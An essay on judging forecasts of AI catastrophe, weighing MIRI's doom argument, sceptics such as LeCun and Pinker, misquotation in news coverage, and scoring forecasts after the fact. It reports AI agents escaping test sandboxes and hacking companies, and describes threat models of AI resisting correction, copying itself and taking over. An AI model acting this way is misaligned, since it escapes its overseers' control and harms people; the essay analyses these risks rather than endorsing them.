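Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance that a dangerous kind of AI arrives by a certain date, assuming no nuclear war. If war has a 1% chance of happening and would prevent the AI from arriving, the unconditional probability is 59.4%, so the forecaster can leave out the condition. Now suppose the 60% instead assumes no deliberate slowdown, and a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening and would delay the AI past the date. The unconditional probability falls to 42%, and anyone who reports 60% without the condition overstates it by nearly half.

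A pessimist who gives a global ban a 1% chance might accurately report their belief by saying "AI will almost certainly kill everyone", without mentioning a ban. The statement would still mislead voters and politicians, because it omits the speaker's belief that they have a choice, even if they are likely to make the wrong one. A newspaper that cuts the condition to save space would mislead readers in the same way, and the condition is short enough to fit in Yudkowsky and Soares's six-word title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

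## When does a warning claim more than the evidence supports?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think a superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They may be right, but a warning can be overstated even if it comes true. For example, someone who says a coin will definitely land heads has claimed too much even if it does.

### From superhuman AI to extinction

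The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads, has published a free essay, *The Problem*, with much the same argument as their book. The essay puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon. Its argument has five main steps.

1. AI won't stop at human level. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and adding computing power to an AI is much easier than evolving a bigger brain. AI could also speed up its own improvement.
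2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about chess, but it keeps trying to win and changes its plans when an opponent interferes. Companies want AI that handles long, difficult projects with the same persistence.
3. The goals will be the wrong ones. Training rewards good behaviour, but nobody can inspect an AI and confirm what it will pursue in new situations. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and they ended up craving sugar and fat and inventing junk food.
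4. The AI will resist correction. Because of instrumental convergence, it will try to keep running, keep its goals and gather resources, which puts it in conflict with people.
5. The AI will win. The book compares humanity's position to that of a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army.

MIRI adds that developers will have to solve many of these problems on the first try, because a failure at this level could leave nobody to learn from it.

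### Three open questions

Kraus (2025) reviewed the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* and found it vivid but unproven. He asks how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one. If a catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three questions, each bad answer must be about 97% likely for the probability of catastrophe to reach 90%. To reach the 99.5% that Yudkowsky has given, each must be about 99.8% likely.

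The book compares alignment to space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security, where small mistakes can be disastrous. Kraus replies that other analogies are more reassuring. For example, nuclear weapons grew out of lethal explosives, while superintelligence would grow out of chatbots that have so far been mostly harmless. Kraus adds that evolution, unlike AI training, had no engineer who could pause it to test the results and make changes.

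Kraus's main reason for optimism is that AI could help researchers solve alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI able to do this would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell right solutions from wrong ones. Taken literally, the second claim also weakens their case, since they are confident that the present proposals are wrong. They could reply that most untested answers to a hard problem fail.

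Kraus questions whether the AI would win. In the book's story, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Kraus argues that better security might have stopped it at several points, and that billions of other AI agents might oppose a takeover. The authors reply that people wouldn't know how to control those agents either, and that the agents might cooperate with one another against us.

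Kraus also finds it implausible that Sable's makers do no real safety testing and that nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. The authors answer that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Events in 2026 gave both sides some support. *One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Duncan Sabien, recounts that AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May and began hacking other companies in July. People learned of this long before any catastrophe, as Kraus would expect. But by the authors' account, OpenAI didn't admit it until the end of July, and the public didn't learn how serious it was until August.

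The authors mostly answer these objections with more arguments and analogies. A good argument might reasonably raise someone's confidence in a step in the reasoning from 60% to 80%, but getting to 97% usually takes a different kind of evidence, such as a theory that has made many correct predictions.

### Can people learn as they go?

Readers who take the danger seriously made a related objection in the comments under *The Problem*. One argued that the essay relies on AI passing human level very quickly. If AIs about as capable as people exist for three years before far stronger ones, researchers can study them and use their help. The commenter thought this made an AI takeover about a third as likely, which would reduce MIRI's 90% to about 30%.

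A defender of the essay replied that a slower pace doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a city raises a dragon that takes ten years to grow up. However much experience people gain with the harmless baby, they must eventually apply it to an adult that can burn the city down, and they can't practise on the adult first.

A critic accepted that the risk can't be zero but denied that failure is therefore likely, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia too. Another commenter quoted Paul Christiano, who makes a similar distinction. He agrees that people must get alignment right on the first "critical" try, but thinks they can learn something from earlier failures.

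The defender then imagined 24 differences between AI that people can safely test and AI that could kill them. Researchers see early signs of 12 and foresee six more, so the other six are surprises. The total risk depends on how likely each surprise is to be fatal. If each has an independent 10% chance of causing disaster, the total risk is 47%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 98%. The dragon analogy is a reason to think there might be surprises, but it doesn't help us judge which estimate is closer.

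The essay's wording also hid some of this uncertainty. One commenter objected to the claim that AI vastly outstrips people as soon as it can do a task at all, "or very soon afterwards", and pointed out that this had not been true of chess, mathematics or writing code. A defender agreed that the line was "decidedly hyperbolic" and suggested saying instead that people usually can't compete "within just a handful of years". The difference matters because the critics expect researchers to learn how to control AI during those years.

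### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the risk one step at a time in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He gave each step a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI that plans and acts strategically | 65% | 65% |
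| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned versions are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned AI seeks power in very harmful ways | 65% | 14% |
| It permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The method lets readers see which numbers they disagree with. Someone who thinks alignment is harder could raise the third number from 40% to 80%, which doubles the overall estimate to about 10%. Carlsmith later raised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

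Yudkowsky thinks estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of several stages tend to come out too low, an error he calls the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, or roughly 2% overall, and Trump won the nomination.

The error has two main causes. People are reluctant to give any step a probability of 95% or more, so every extra step lowers the overall probability. They also forget, when they estimate a later step, to assume that the earlier ones have happened. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, and an AI that has already seized power in harmful ways has probably beaten some of the defences against it.

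A chain can also leave out other routes to the same disaster. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) gives a 90% chance that today's AIs do roughly what people intend in the vast majority of cases and, if so, an 80% chance that this will stay true through early superintelligence. The chance of both is 72%. RohanS also believes that such AIs would still carry more than a 10% risk of existential catastrophe because of the rare exceptions. By these estimates, this route contributes more than 7.2% to the total risk.

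But the other 28% covers worse-behaved AI. If the risk there were 50%, it would add 14 percentage points and bring the total to about 21%. People can also cause a disaster with AI that obeys them. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists misuse of AI for cyberattacks or weapons, and the concentration of power in a few hands, as well as loss of control. These causes can overlap, so adding their probabilities would count some disasters twice.

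The bias can go the other way if the forecaster lists what must go right. Suppose survival requires five things, each with an 80% chance. Then the chance of survival is only 33%, and the chance of catastrophe is 67%. A forecaster can check for this bias by listing both what must go right for survival and what must go wrong for catastrophe. If one list gives a 33% chance of survival and the other a 5% chance of catastrophe, the two add up to 38% instead of 100%, so at least one list is wrong.

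### A poster and a percentage

A poster from the protest group Stop AI reads "AI WILL KILL US ALL". In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) compares it with a November 2026 post by Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris wrote that there is "a very real possibility (maybe 20%)" that within a year misaligned AI will stop you from living normally. He wrote that you might be dead, enslaved, or suffering from collateral damage such as a major war.

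Wennerberg complains that such warnings obscure the danger with "dry qualifiers", while the protesters are at least clear. He thinks most people who believed these numbers would be terrified, so a calm, precise post makes readers doubt that the writer believes them. He also finds Evan Hubinger's much shorter warning unconvincing, because it sounds like a fun fact.

Calm is poor evidence of insincerity, since surgeons and pilots also discuss death calmly. The poster is clear, but it turns Shlegeris's one-in-five chance into a certainty and omits the possibility of surviving. Wennerberg then imagines believing in a 10–50% chance of human extinction next year. Shlegeris didn't write that, since his 20% would include a war that leaves most people alive.

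A warning can keep the qualifiers that matter and still be blunt. Shlegeris could have written, "There's about a one-in-five chance that AI will wreck your life within a year, and it may kill you." That is too long for a poster, but it is easy to understand and faithful to his view.

Others object to the percentage itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when the public hears "10%" from someone who leads alignment science, they assume it is an expert estimate. That is a good reason to avoid decimals, which make a guess look even more like a measurement. Robins's published estimate rose fivefold in about a year, from 3.38% to 17.42% in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), so it isn't accurate to a hundredth of a percentage point.

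### How quotation changes a warning

In a lecture in Toronto on 10 November 2026, Christiano said "I think for most people in this room" the most likely cause of death is an AI accident (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). *OpenAI Board Member Warns AI Takeover Could Be Months Away* (Dellinger, 2026) leaves out "I think", which makes his opinion sound more like a finding.

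The sentence is also easy to misread, because the most likely cause of death needn't be probable. Cancer is the leading cause of death in Canada but accounts for only about a quarter of deaths, so AI could overtake it with a probability well below 50%.

*OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved" in One Year* (Wilkins, 2026) cited Dellinger's article four days later and made bigger changes. Wilkins attributed Shlegeris's 20% sentence to Christiano, although Dellinger had attributed it correctly. He also wrote that a coin toss may be "the best odds we get" over the next year or so. Christiano had given those odds for the next three years on the most reckless course, in which companies build AI as fast as they can. The next day, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал (2026) also attributed the 20% to Christiano.

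An accurate quotation can appear under a misleading headline. A week after the lecture, Constantin (2026) quoted Christiano as saying that the risk looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", under the headline *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Christiano's words could also describe a lower estimate, such as the 4% one-year risk of losing control that he gave in September, which is already closer to 10% than to 1% if you compare ratios. He did describe reasons for greater worry, so his estimate has probably risen, but the quotation doesn't show by how much.

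Campaigners can mislead people by choosing whom to quote, even if every quotation is accurate. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* recommends quotations from Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, all about how badly things could go. It gives none from researchers who think the danger is remote. If a listener is sceptical, the guide suggests replying that "the people who know the technology best" are worried and then pointing to these quotations. The same guide tells readers to acknowledge uncertainty and to present several viewpoints "when appropriate", which seems to include when a sceptic asks whether the risk is real.

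A single expert can be quoted giving very different estimates. MIRI quotes Hinton as saying that, if he were advising governments, he would give a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years. It also quotes him as saying, "I actually think the risk is more than 50%". He may have meant the first as a cautious figure for officials and the second as his own belief. MIRI deserves credit for printing both, since either alone would misrepresent his view.

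### "Everyone will die" or "nobody knows"

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence disagree about how to argue for it. Some want MIRI to stop expressing near-certainty and tell the public that experts are hopelessly split, that nobody therefore knows whether superintelligence would be safe, and that this is reason enough to stop. Defenders of MIRI reply that its leaders are sure, and that saying "we don't know" would misrepresent what they believe.

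Much of this dispute is about who "we" refers to in "we don't know". The statement is true if it means humanity, because nobody has evidence that would settle the matter, but false if it means Yudkowsky and Soares. "Everyone will die" honestly reports what they expect, but listeners may take it for an established scientific result. A speaker can avoid both problems by saying, "I think this would almost certainly kill everyone. Many experts disagree, and nobody can yet prove who is right."

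The critics also doubt that claiming near-certainty persuades people. It sounds crazy to many, and it lets opponents attack the weakest part of the case. Someone who refutes the claim that doom is 99% certain may seem to have shown there is nothing to worry about, when the risk could still be 20%. AI researchers may also resent being told, as settled fact, something about their own field that they strongly disbelieve.

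MIRI's defenders answer that it is one voice among many and has no duty to speak for the experts as a whole. A group that promised to argue only for the average view might have to argue against its own beliefs, and the public would not hear an unusual view that could be correct. One critic also conceded that some people told the odds were 50% would be willing to take the risk.

Nobody seems to have tested these two messages against each other. Whichever works better, "nobody knows" justifies stopping only if it comes with an argument that the risk could be large and that stopping would not be worse. Kraus makes part of that argument when he writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

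### Testing a warning

These questions help show whether a warning claims too much. Dellinger quotes a good warning to apply them to. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wrote in November that he felt "very worried that humanity might no longer be in control" of its future within 3–12 months.

- How sure would the speaker have to be of each step? Lifland says only that this "might" happen, so he needs much less evidence than someone who says it will.
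- Which steps does the evidence support? He was responding to research suggesting that AI is greatly speeding up its own development. That is evidence about how soon very powerful AI might arrive, but not about whether people could control it.
- Would a different number change the wording? "Very worried" could describe a 5% chance or a 60% chance. The phrase is unlikely to overclaim, but only because it says so little about the size of the risk.
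- Has someone made it stronger? Dellinger introduces Lifland as another person "saying that the end is nigh". Lifland wrote about losing control, not extinction.
- Who is missing? Dellinger quotes Christiano, Lifland and Shlegeris, who are all alarmed. He does mention that some such researchers work for nonprofits that need to raise money, but he quotes no expert who thinks they are wrong.

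## When does a dismissal claim more than the evidence supports?

The statement that AI will not kill everyone is also a forecast. Taken literally, it gives extinction a probability of zero, and it needs evidence just as a forecast of 99% does. But many of the best-known dismissals are different claims, and some are compatible with the warnings.

### What the dismissers said

President Trump's dismissal is the most absolute. On 14 September 2026 he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and said the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" was a hoax, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026) reports that he told a technology conference by phone the same day that "the robots will not be taking over". A week later he softened slightly, promising "We will be careful" and adding that law enforcement would "rein things in if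 we have to", according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). Wilkins's *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (2026) reports that at the end of the month he abruptly ended a session with reporters when one began to challenge the hoax claim.

Yann LeCun is nearly as confident. He isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). On 12 October he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026). He also said AI doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which leaves room for a small risk. The investor Marc Andreessen flatly denied the risk in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, writing that AI would no more come alive than a toaster would.

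Other critics mainly object to the attention extinction gets. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told The Guardian in September that Terminator scenarios were a large distraction from real issues, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Someone could agree with her and still think the risk is high. The technology critic Paris Marx goes further, and is quoted by Wennerberg as calling the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that hypes AI companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. Marx's criticism combines a claim about the danger with a claim about motives, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

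Gary Marcus mostly argues that the evidence is weak. He expects superintelligence to arrive eventually but doubts that machines are trying to take over or will be soon. He also says he has never seen anyone explain with any sophistication how machines would kill every last person. He claims in his headline that AI won't kill all humans "by 2030", which would still be true if it did so in 2050.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also stops short of a flat denial. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), addressed to the writer of the blog Astral Codex Ten, he calls most doom scenarios "preposterous", but his subtitle begins "The dangers of AI are real". Any detailed story about the future is improbable, including one in which everything turns out well. So even if Pinker is right about most of the scenarios, he still has to explain why the total risk, including routes nobody has imagined,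 is low.

### "Present AI is too limited"

In Seoul, LeCun said that present AI isn't smart enough to control humanity, and that outside mathematics and software it only reproduces what people already know. He is probably right that today's models couldn't take over the world. But Evan Hubinger's forecast runs to 2036, so to dismiss it, LeCun also has to argue that AI won't improve enough in the next ten years.

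Arguments of this kind have a poor record. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) describes a debate from 2022, when OpenAI's GPT-3 couldn't reliably say how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two. Alexander expected larger models to answer such questions correctly and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 answered them correctly. In 2023 Pinker pointed out that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially. By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids.

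LeCun's exception for mathematics and software is large, since AI research consists mostly of the two. In November the evaluation group METR reported that AI research inside Anthropic was accelerating, and many forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier.

These results refute claims about what AI can't do, but they don't show that a catastrophe is likely, because an AI that can prove theorems doesn't necessarily have harmful goals or the means to kill anyone. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who takes the danger very seriously, thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he calls it "unlikely" that humanity will lose control in 2027 and worries that some people are overreacting to the latest evidence.

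The results are also consistent with much of Pinker's main argument. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. That second limit matters least in mathematics, where proofs don't require experiments. But an AI designing a virus would probably still have to test it on living cells.

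Alexander replies that abilities tend to improve together. The models best at translation, for example, are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training. He expects progress to level off eventually but sees no good argument that this will happen below human level. Pinker's argument is a good reason to doubt that AI will become all-powerful overnight, but it doesn't establish how much power an AI would need to be dangerous.

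### "Earlier predictions of doom failed"

On 21 September Trump wrote that the people warning about AI were the same ones who had said of global warming, "We'll all be dead in twelve years." He didn't name them. If he meant the "twelve years" slogan that spread after a UN climate report in 2018, that period doesn't end until 2030.

Suppose, though, that he is right about the people, and that they have raised ten alarms, all of them false. A simple formula called Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next alarm is real by adding one to the number of real alarms and two to the total. That gives 1 ÷ 12, or about 8%. The formula is crude, but it shows why even a bad record justifies doubt more easily than a claim of no risk. (Most AI extinction forecasts haven't reached their deadlines, so they haven't failed yet.)

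UnHerd (2026) offers a better version of the argument, that extinction by a superintelligence seems unlikely because people have survived earthquakes, famines, plagues, ice ages and nuclear bombs. Our species has lasted roughly 300,000 years, which is excellent evidence that volcanoes and ice ages rarely wipe out humanity, but much weaker evidence about newer dangers. If nuclear weapons had carried a 1% chance of extinction every year since 1945, we would still have had a 44% chance of surviving until now, and we have no experience with superintelligence.

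### "The warnings are marketing"

In *I don't believe AI will kill us all*, Tenbarge (2026) describes a "billionaire campaign to profit from your panic". In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Trump's adviser David Sacks also thinks the panic is manufactured, but Basu reports that he blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. LeCun, however, called the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

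The evidence from September fits LeCun's view better. RTL Today reported that the alarm sent stocks falling. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that researchers at OpenAI backed the warning Jacob Coxon had made when he left its rival, Anthropic. The worry is also much older than the companies. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

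Marcus makes a stronger version of the complaint, which doesn't require anyone to be lying. He accepts that at least some companies believe their warnings, but thinks the warnings have made them richer and more powerful because investors "toss in billions more" each time. He could be right both that those companies are sincere and that they have benefited.

Even proof that the warnings were a marketing campaign would only be a reason to give them less weight. If a salesman tells you that your lift is dangerous, his commission is a good reason to call an independent inspector, but it isn't evidence that the lift is safe. The people who dismiss the warnings have interests too, though these don't make them wrong. LeCun runs a company building a different kind of AI, Andreessen invests in AI companies, and Trump, according to Basu, sees the AI boom as his own.

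### "Machines have no drive to dominate"

Andreessen argues that evolution gave animals a will to survive and compete, and that nothing has given one to computers. This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI to hate us, but he needs to answer MIRI and others, who argue that an AI could harm people simply because they are in the way of a task.

In 2026, experimental agents escaped from OpenAI's test environments, or sandboxes, and attacked companies including Hugging Face, which runs a site where people store code. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes. If he is right, this is a small example of agents attacking a company without any wish to dominate anyone.

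The incident shows that a lack of ambition is not enough to make agents safe, but it doesn't show that more capable ones would go on to kill people. To claim that the risk is near zero, a sceptic would need evidence that future AI won't pursue its tasks in ways that put it in serious conflict with people, or that people would always win such a conflict.

### "Engineers will fix the problems"

LeCun expects people to deal with problems as they appear. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to break down the arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast, including his. In their account, LeCun argues that people have found countermeasures to new technologies throughout history, and that discoveries spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. He also argues that if hostile AIs try to manipulate people,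 personal AI assistants will block them much as a spam filter blocks junk mail.

Roman Yampolskiy gave the opposite view on the same podcast. He argued that people recover from ordinary security failures but not from extinction, so permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a hundred years or more. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the current state of the technology and agree that extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree about matters such as how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

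LeCun said in Seoul that, with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Jets are very safe now, partly because investigators learned from crashes that killed hundreds of people. This method works as long as each failure leaves enough people alive to learn from it. Suppose 100 AI failures are serious enough to end in catastrophe if nobody contains them, and engineers have a 99% chance of containing each one. The chance that they contain all 100 is 37%. If the chance for each failure is 99.99%, the chance of containing all 100 is 99%.

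LeCun doesn't seem to think today's engineers are that good. He called the recent incidents "totally preventable", but nobody prevented them, and he said that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. Still, people discovered the leaks and can repair them, which is how he expects things to go. His argument supports a low risk if AI improves slowly enough for the repairs to keep up. He and Yampolskiy disagree mainly about whether it will.

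### Arguments that add up

None of these arguments comes close to showing that the risk is zero, but together they could justify a very low estimate even if none is decisive alone. Suppose someone starts at 10%, which is odds of one to nine, and decides that each of the five arguments halves the odds. If the arguments are independent, the result is about 0.35%, almost the same as the median superforecaster's 0.38% in 2022. The halving is made up for illustration, and the arguments aren't fully independent, since "engineers will fix it" depends partly on AI improving slowly.

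The superforecasters' reasons are also harder to refute than the claim that AI is too stupid to be dangerous. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration already expected very powerful AI by 2100, so their low estimate can't depend mainly on AI staying weak. The results of 2026 therefore do little to undermine it.

The sceptics' case depends on how hard a catastrophe would be to bring about. An AI would need physical power as well as intelligence, governments would react to smaller disasters first, and some people live on remote islands or work in submarines. The scenario *AI 2027* answers the last point. In a passage that Pinker (2026) quotes in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, drones hunt down the few survivors of a biological attack, including sailors on submarines. But by that point in the story the AI has already covered the prairies and icecaps with factories,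 and the sceptics doubt that people would let it get so far.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who distrust all estimates of the probability of extinction, make the fullest case for expecting something less dramatic in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to remain a tool that people can control and to change the world over decades. The word doesn't mean unimportant, since their examples of normal technologies include electricity and the internet.

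"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes between inventing new AI methods, building useful products, and adopting those products. Invention can be very fast while adoption is slow. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals, banks and power companies have even more reason to be careful with AI, and laws often require them to be.

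Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. A brilliant AI has little power unless somebody gives it some, and they think it would first have to prove itself in less important jobs. An AI that followed instructions so literally that the results were disastrous would fail in those jobs, long before anyone trusted it with important ones. Companies can also limit what an AI can access, monitor it, and build in ways to shut it down. Competition doesn't always reward recklessness, and self-driving car companies with poor safety records have dropped out of the industry.

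This is a serious argument, and a mathematical breakthrough doesn't refute it, because it never depended on AI being bad at mathematics. The attack on Hugging Face is a bigger problem for it. Those agents were experimental, so it didn't matter how slowly hospitals and banks were adopting AI. AI companies can also start using a new model for their own research the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that better access controls would have stopped the attack, and they may be right, but that makes safety depend on companies using those controls.

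The essay supports a low estimate of risk for the next few decades. It treats an AI catastrophe caused by misaligned goals as speculative but doesn't claim to rule it out. It recommends making society more resilient, which would help even if its assessment turned out to be wrong.

### Who has to prove what?

Suppose an engineer tells a town that the dam above it has a 1% chance of failing this year. The town would be wise to lower the water level, even though the dam will almost certainly hold. If a second engineer says there is no need because there is no risk, the town should ask her for much stronger evidence. If the true risk were 0.5%, lowering the water would still be wise and following the second engineer's advice would be dangerous.

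A government can have good reason to take precautions against an AI catastrophe, such as human extinction, even if the risk is only 1%. People who argue for caution therefore don't have to show that a catastrophe is likely, but people who argue against it on the grounds that there is no risk have to rule out even 1%. They could instead argue that the precautions wouldn't work or would cost too much, without claiming that extinction is impossible.

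Evidence can sometimes justify dismissing a fear of catastrophe. When critics feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth, physicists pointed out that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions in the atmosphere for billions of years. No comparable evidence exists for superintelligence. Moving from the median AI researcher's 5% chance of doom to one in a million takes evidence that is about 50,000 times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't. Extreme confidence in doom also requires strong evidence, since moving from 5% to 99% takes evidence that is about 1,900 times as likely if AI is deadly as if it isn't.

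The obvious objection is that this reasoning would justify alarm about anything. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill everyone on Earth by magic unless you hand over your wallet. You can't prove that he is bluffing, so if a tiny chance of an enormous loss were always enough reason to act, you would have to pay him and anyone else who made the same threat. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

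The reply is right about anyone whose whole argument is that nobody can rule out a catastrophe. A case for caution needs positive reasons to think the risk is around 1%, and not a billionth of that. The stranger has none, so nobody has to engage with the stranger's claim. For AI, there is a proposed mechanism, some minor incidents that resemble it, and a large group of published researchers who typically put the risk at 5%. Sceptics can reasonably find all of that unconvincing, but they have to engage with it.

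Precautions can also carry small risks of disaster. Trump told reporters that America will be in "a very bad position" if it doesn't "win AI" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Other critics fear that strict limits would leave AI in the hands of a few companies or governments. Someone who thinks a 1% risk justifies slowing AI down has to take a 1% risk from slowing it down just as seriously. A 1% risk is therefore a much better argument for secure test environments and outside inspections than for a worldwide ban.

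People who disagree strongly about the risk may still want similar policies. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, notes that Alexander gives extinction a 25–30% chance, while Pinker calls such numbers "moods with decimal points". By her reading, both think AI is dangerous and governments should regulate it but not ban it.

### Testing a dismissal

The questions that help with warnings also work for dismissals, and LeCun's interview with Forlini is a good one to try them on.

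Dismissers have an advantage, because a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong and LeCun needs only one of them to be practically impossible. But he has to be extremely sure of that one, and the interview's main evidence is about badly designed sandboxes, which tells us little about more powerful AI ten years from now.

Someone who says he is "not worried at all" could put the risk at one in a billion, or he could put it at one in a thousand and not be troubled by it. A reporter could find out which by asking him for a rough figure.

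In the headline, he has "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the article, that phrase refers to the recent incidents with rogue AI agents, and his words about extinction are "at all". The meaning is similar, but "zero" sounds more like a probability, which can make the claim seem stronger.

Forlini does well to include the experts who disagree with LeCun. She says in her first paragraph that he shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and that he is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned.

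## How can anyone tell whether a catastrophe forecast was wrong?

Evan Hubinger has given AI a more than 10% chance of killing all humans by September 2036. Humanity's survival until then wouldn't prove him wrong, although many people will say it did. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 11% also puts the chance of survival at 89%, so they expect humanity to survive. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it can count for or against the forecasts in between, and anyone can calculate by how much.

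### Scoring a probability

The usual way to judge forecasters is to collect many of their forecasts and check their calibration. If someone gives a hundred events a 10% chance each, about ten should happen. But calibration alone isn't enough. In a town where it rains one day in ten, a forecaster who says 10% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

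The Brier score also rewards forecasters for telling wet days from dry ones. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it stays dry. Her overall score is her average over many forecasts, and lower is better.

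Forecasters get the best Brier score on average by saying what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 10% chance of happening. If she says so, her expected score is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01, or 0.09. If she says 0.1% instead, her expected score is about 0.0998, which is worse because lower scores are better.

Extinction can happen only once, so a forecaster's score can't be averaged over many cases. If a decade passes safely, a forecaster who gave extinction a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.01, where lower is better. One who said 0.1% gets 0.000001, and one who said 0% gets a perfect 0. The lowest forecast would score best after a safe decade even if the true risk had been 50%.

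### What a safe decade would prove

Instead of asking who scored best, we can ask how much a safe decade should change our trust in each forecaster. Suppose Clara gives extinction within ten years a 10% chance and Dev gives it 0.1%. You have no idea which of them is right, so you start with even odds. Clara gave survival a probability of 0.9, and Dev gave it 0.999. If humanity survives, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief after new evidence, gives the new chance that Clara is right:

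(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.999) = 0.474

After ten safe years, your credence in Clara's forecast is still about 47%. If she had forecast a 95% chance of catastrophe, it would be 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.999), or about 5%.

| Clara's chance of extinction within the decade | Your credence in Clara after a safe decade |
|---|---|
| 1% | 49.8% |
| 10% | 47.4% |
| 25% | 42.9% |
| 50% | 33.4% |
| 95% | 4.8% |
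| 99.5% | 0.5% |

Survival is strong evidence against a forecaster who was nearly certain of extinction, but hardly any evidence against one who gave it a moderate chance. It also adds little support for Dev's forecast, raising the probability that Dev is right from 50% to 53%. If Clara kept giving each new decade a 10% risk, it would take about 280 safe years for the probability that she is right to fall to 5%.

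Real people consider a range of probabilities, not just two, and how far they should change their estimate depends on how confident they already were. In an example from *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, the same data lower an open-minded person's best guess from 1% to about 0.64%, but a confident person's only to about 0.99%.

The calculation also works only for forecasts that cover the decade. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Geoffrey Irving used to be chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, so people are likely to quote him for years. He also writes that people's actions over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, but the deaths themselves could come later, so humanity's survival to 2036 wouldn't show that his forecast was wrong.

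### Nobody left to keep score

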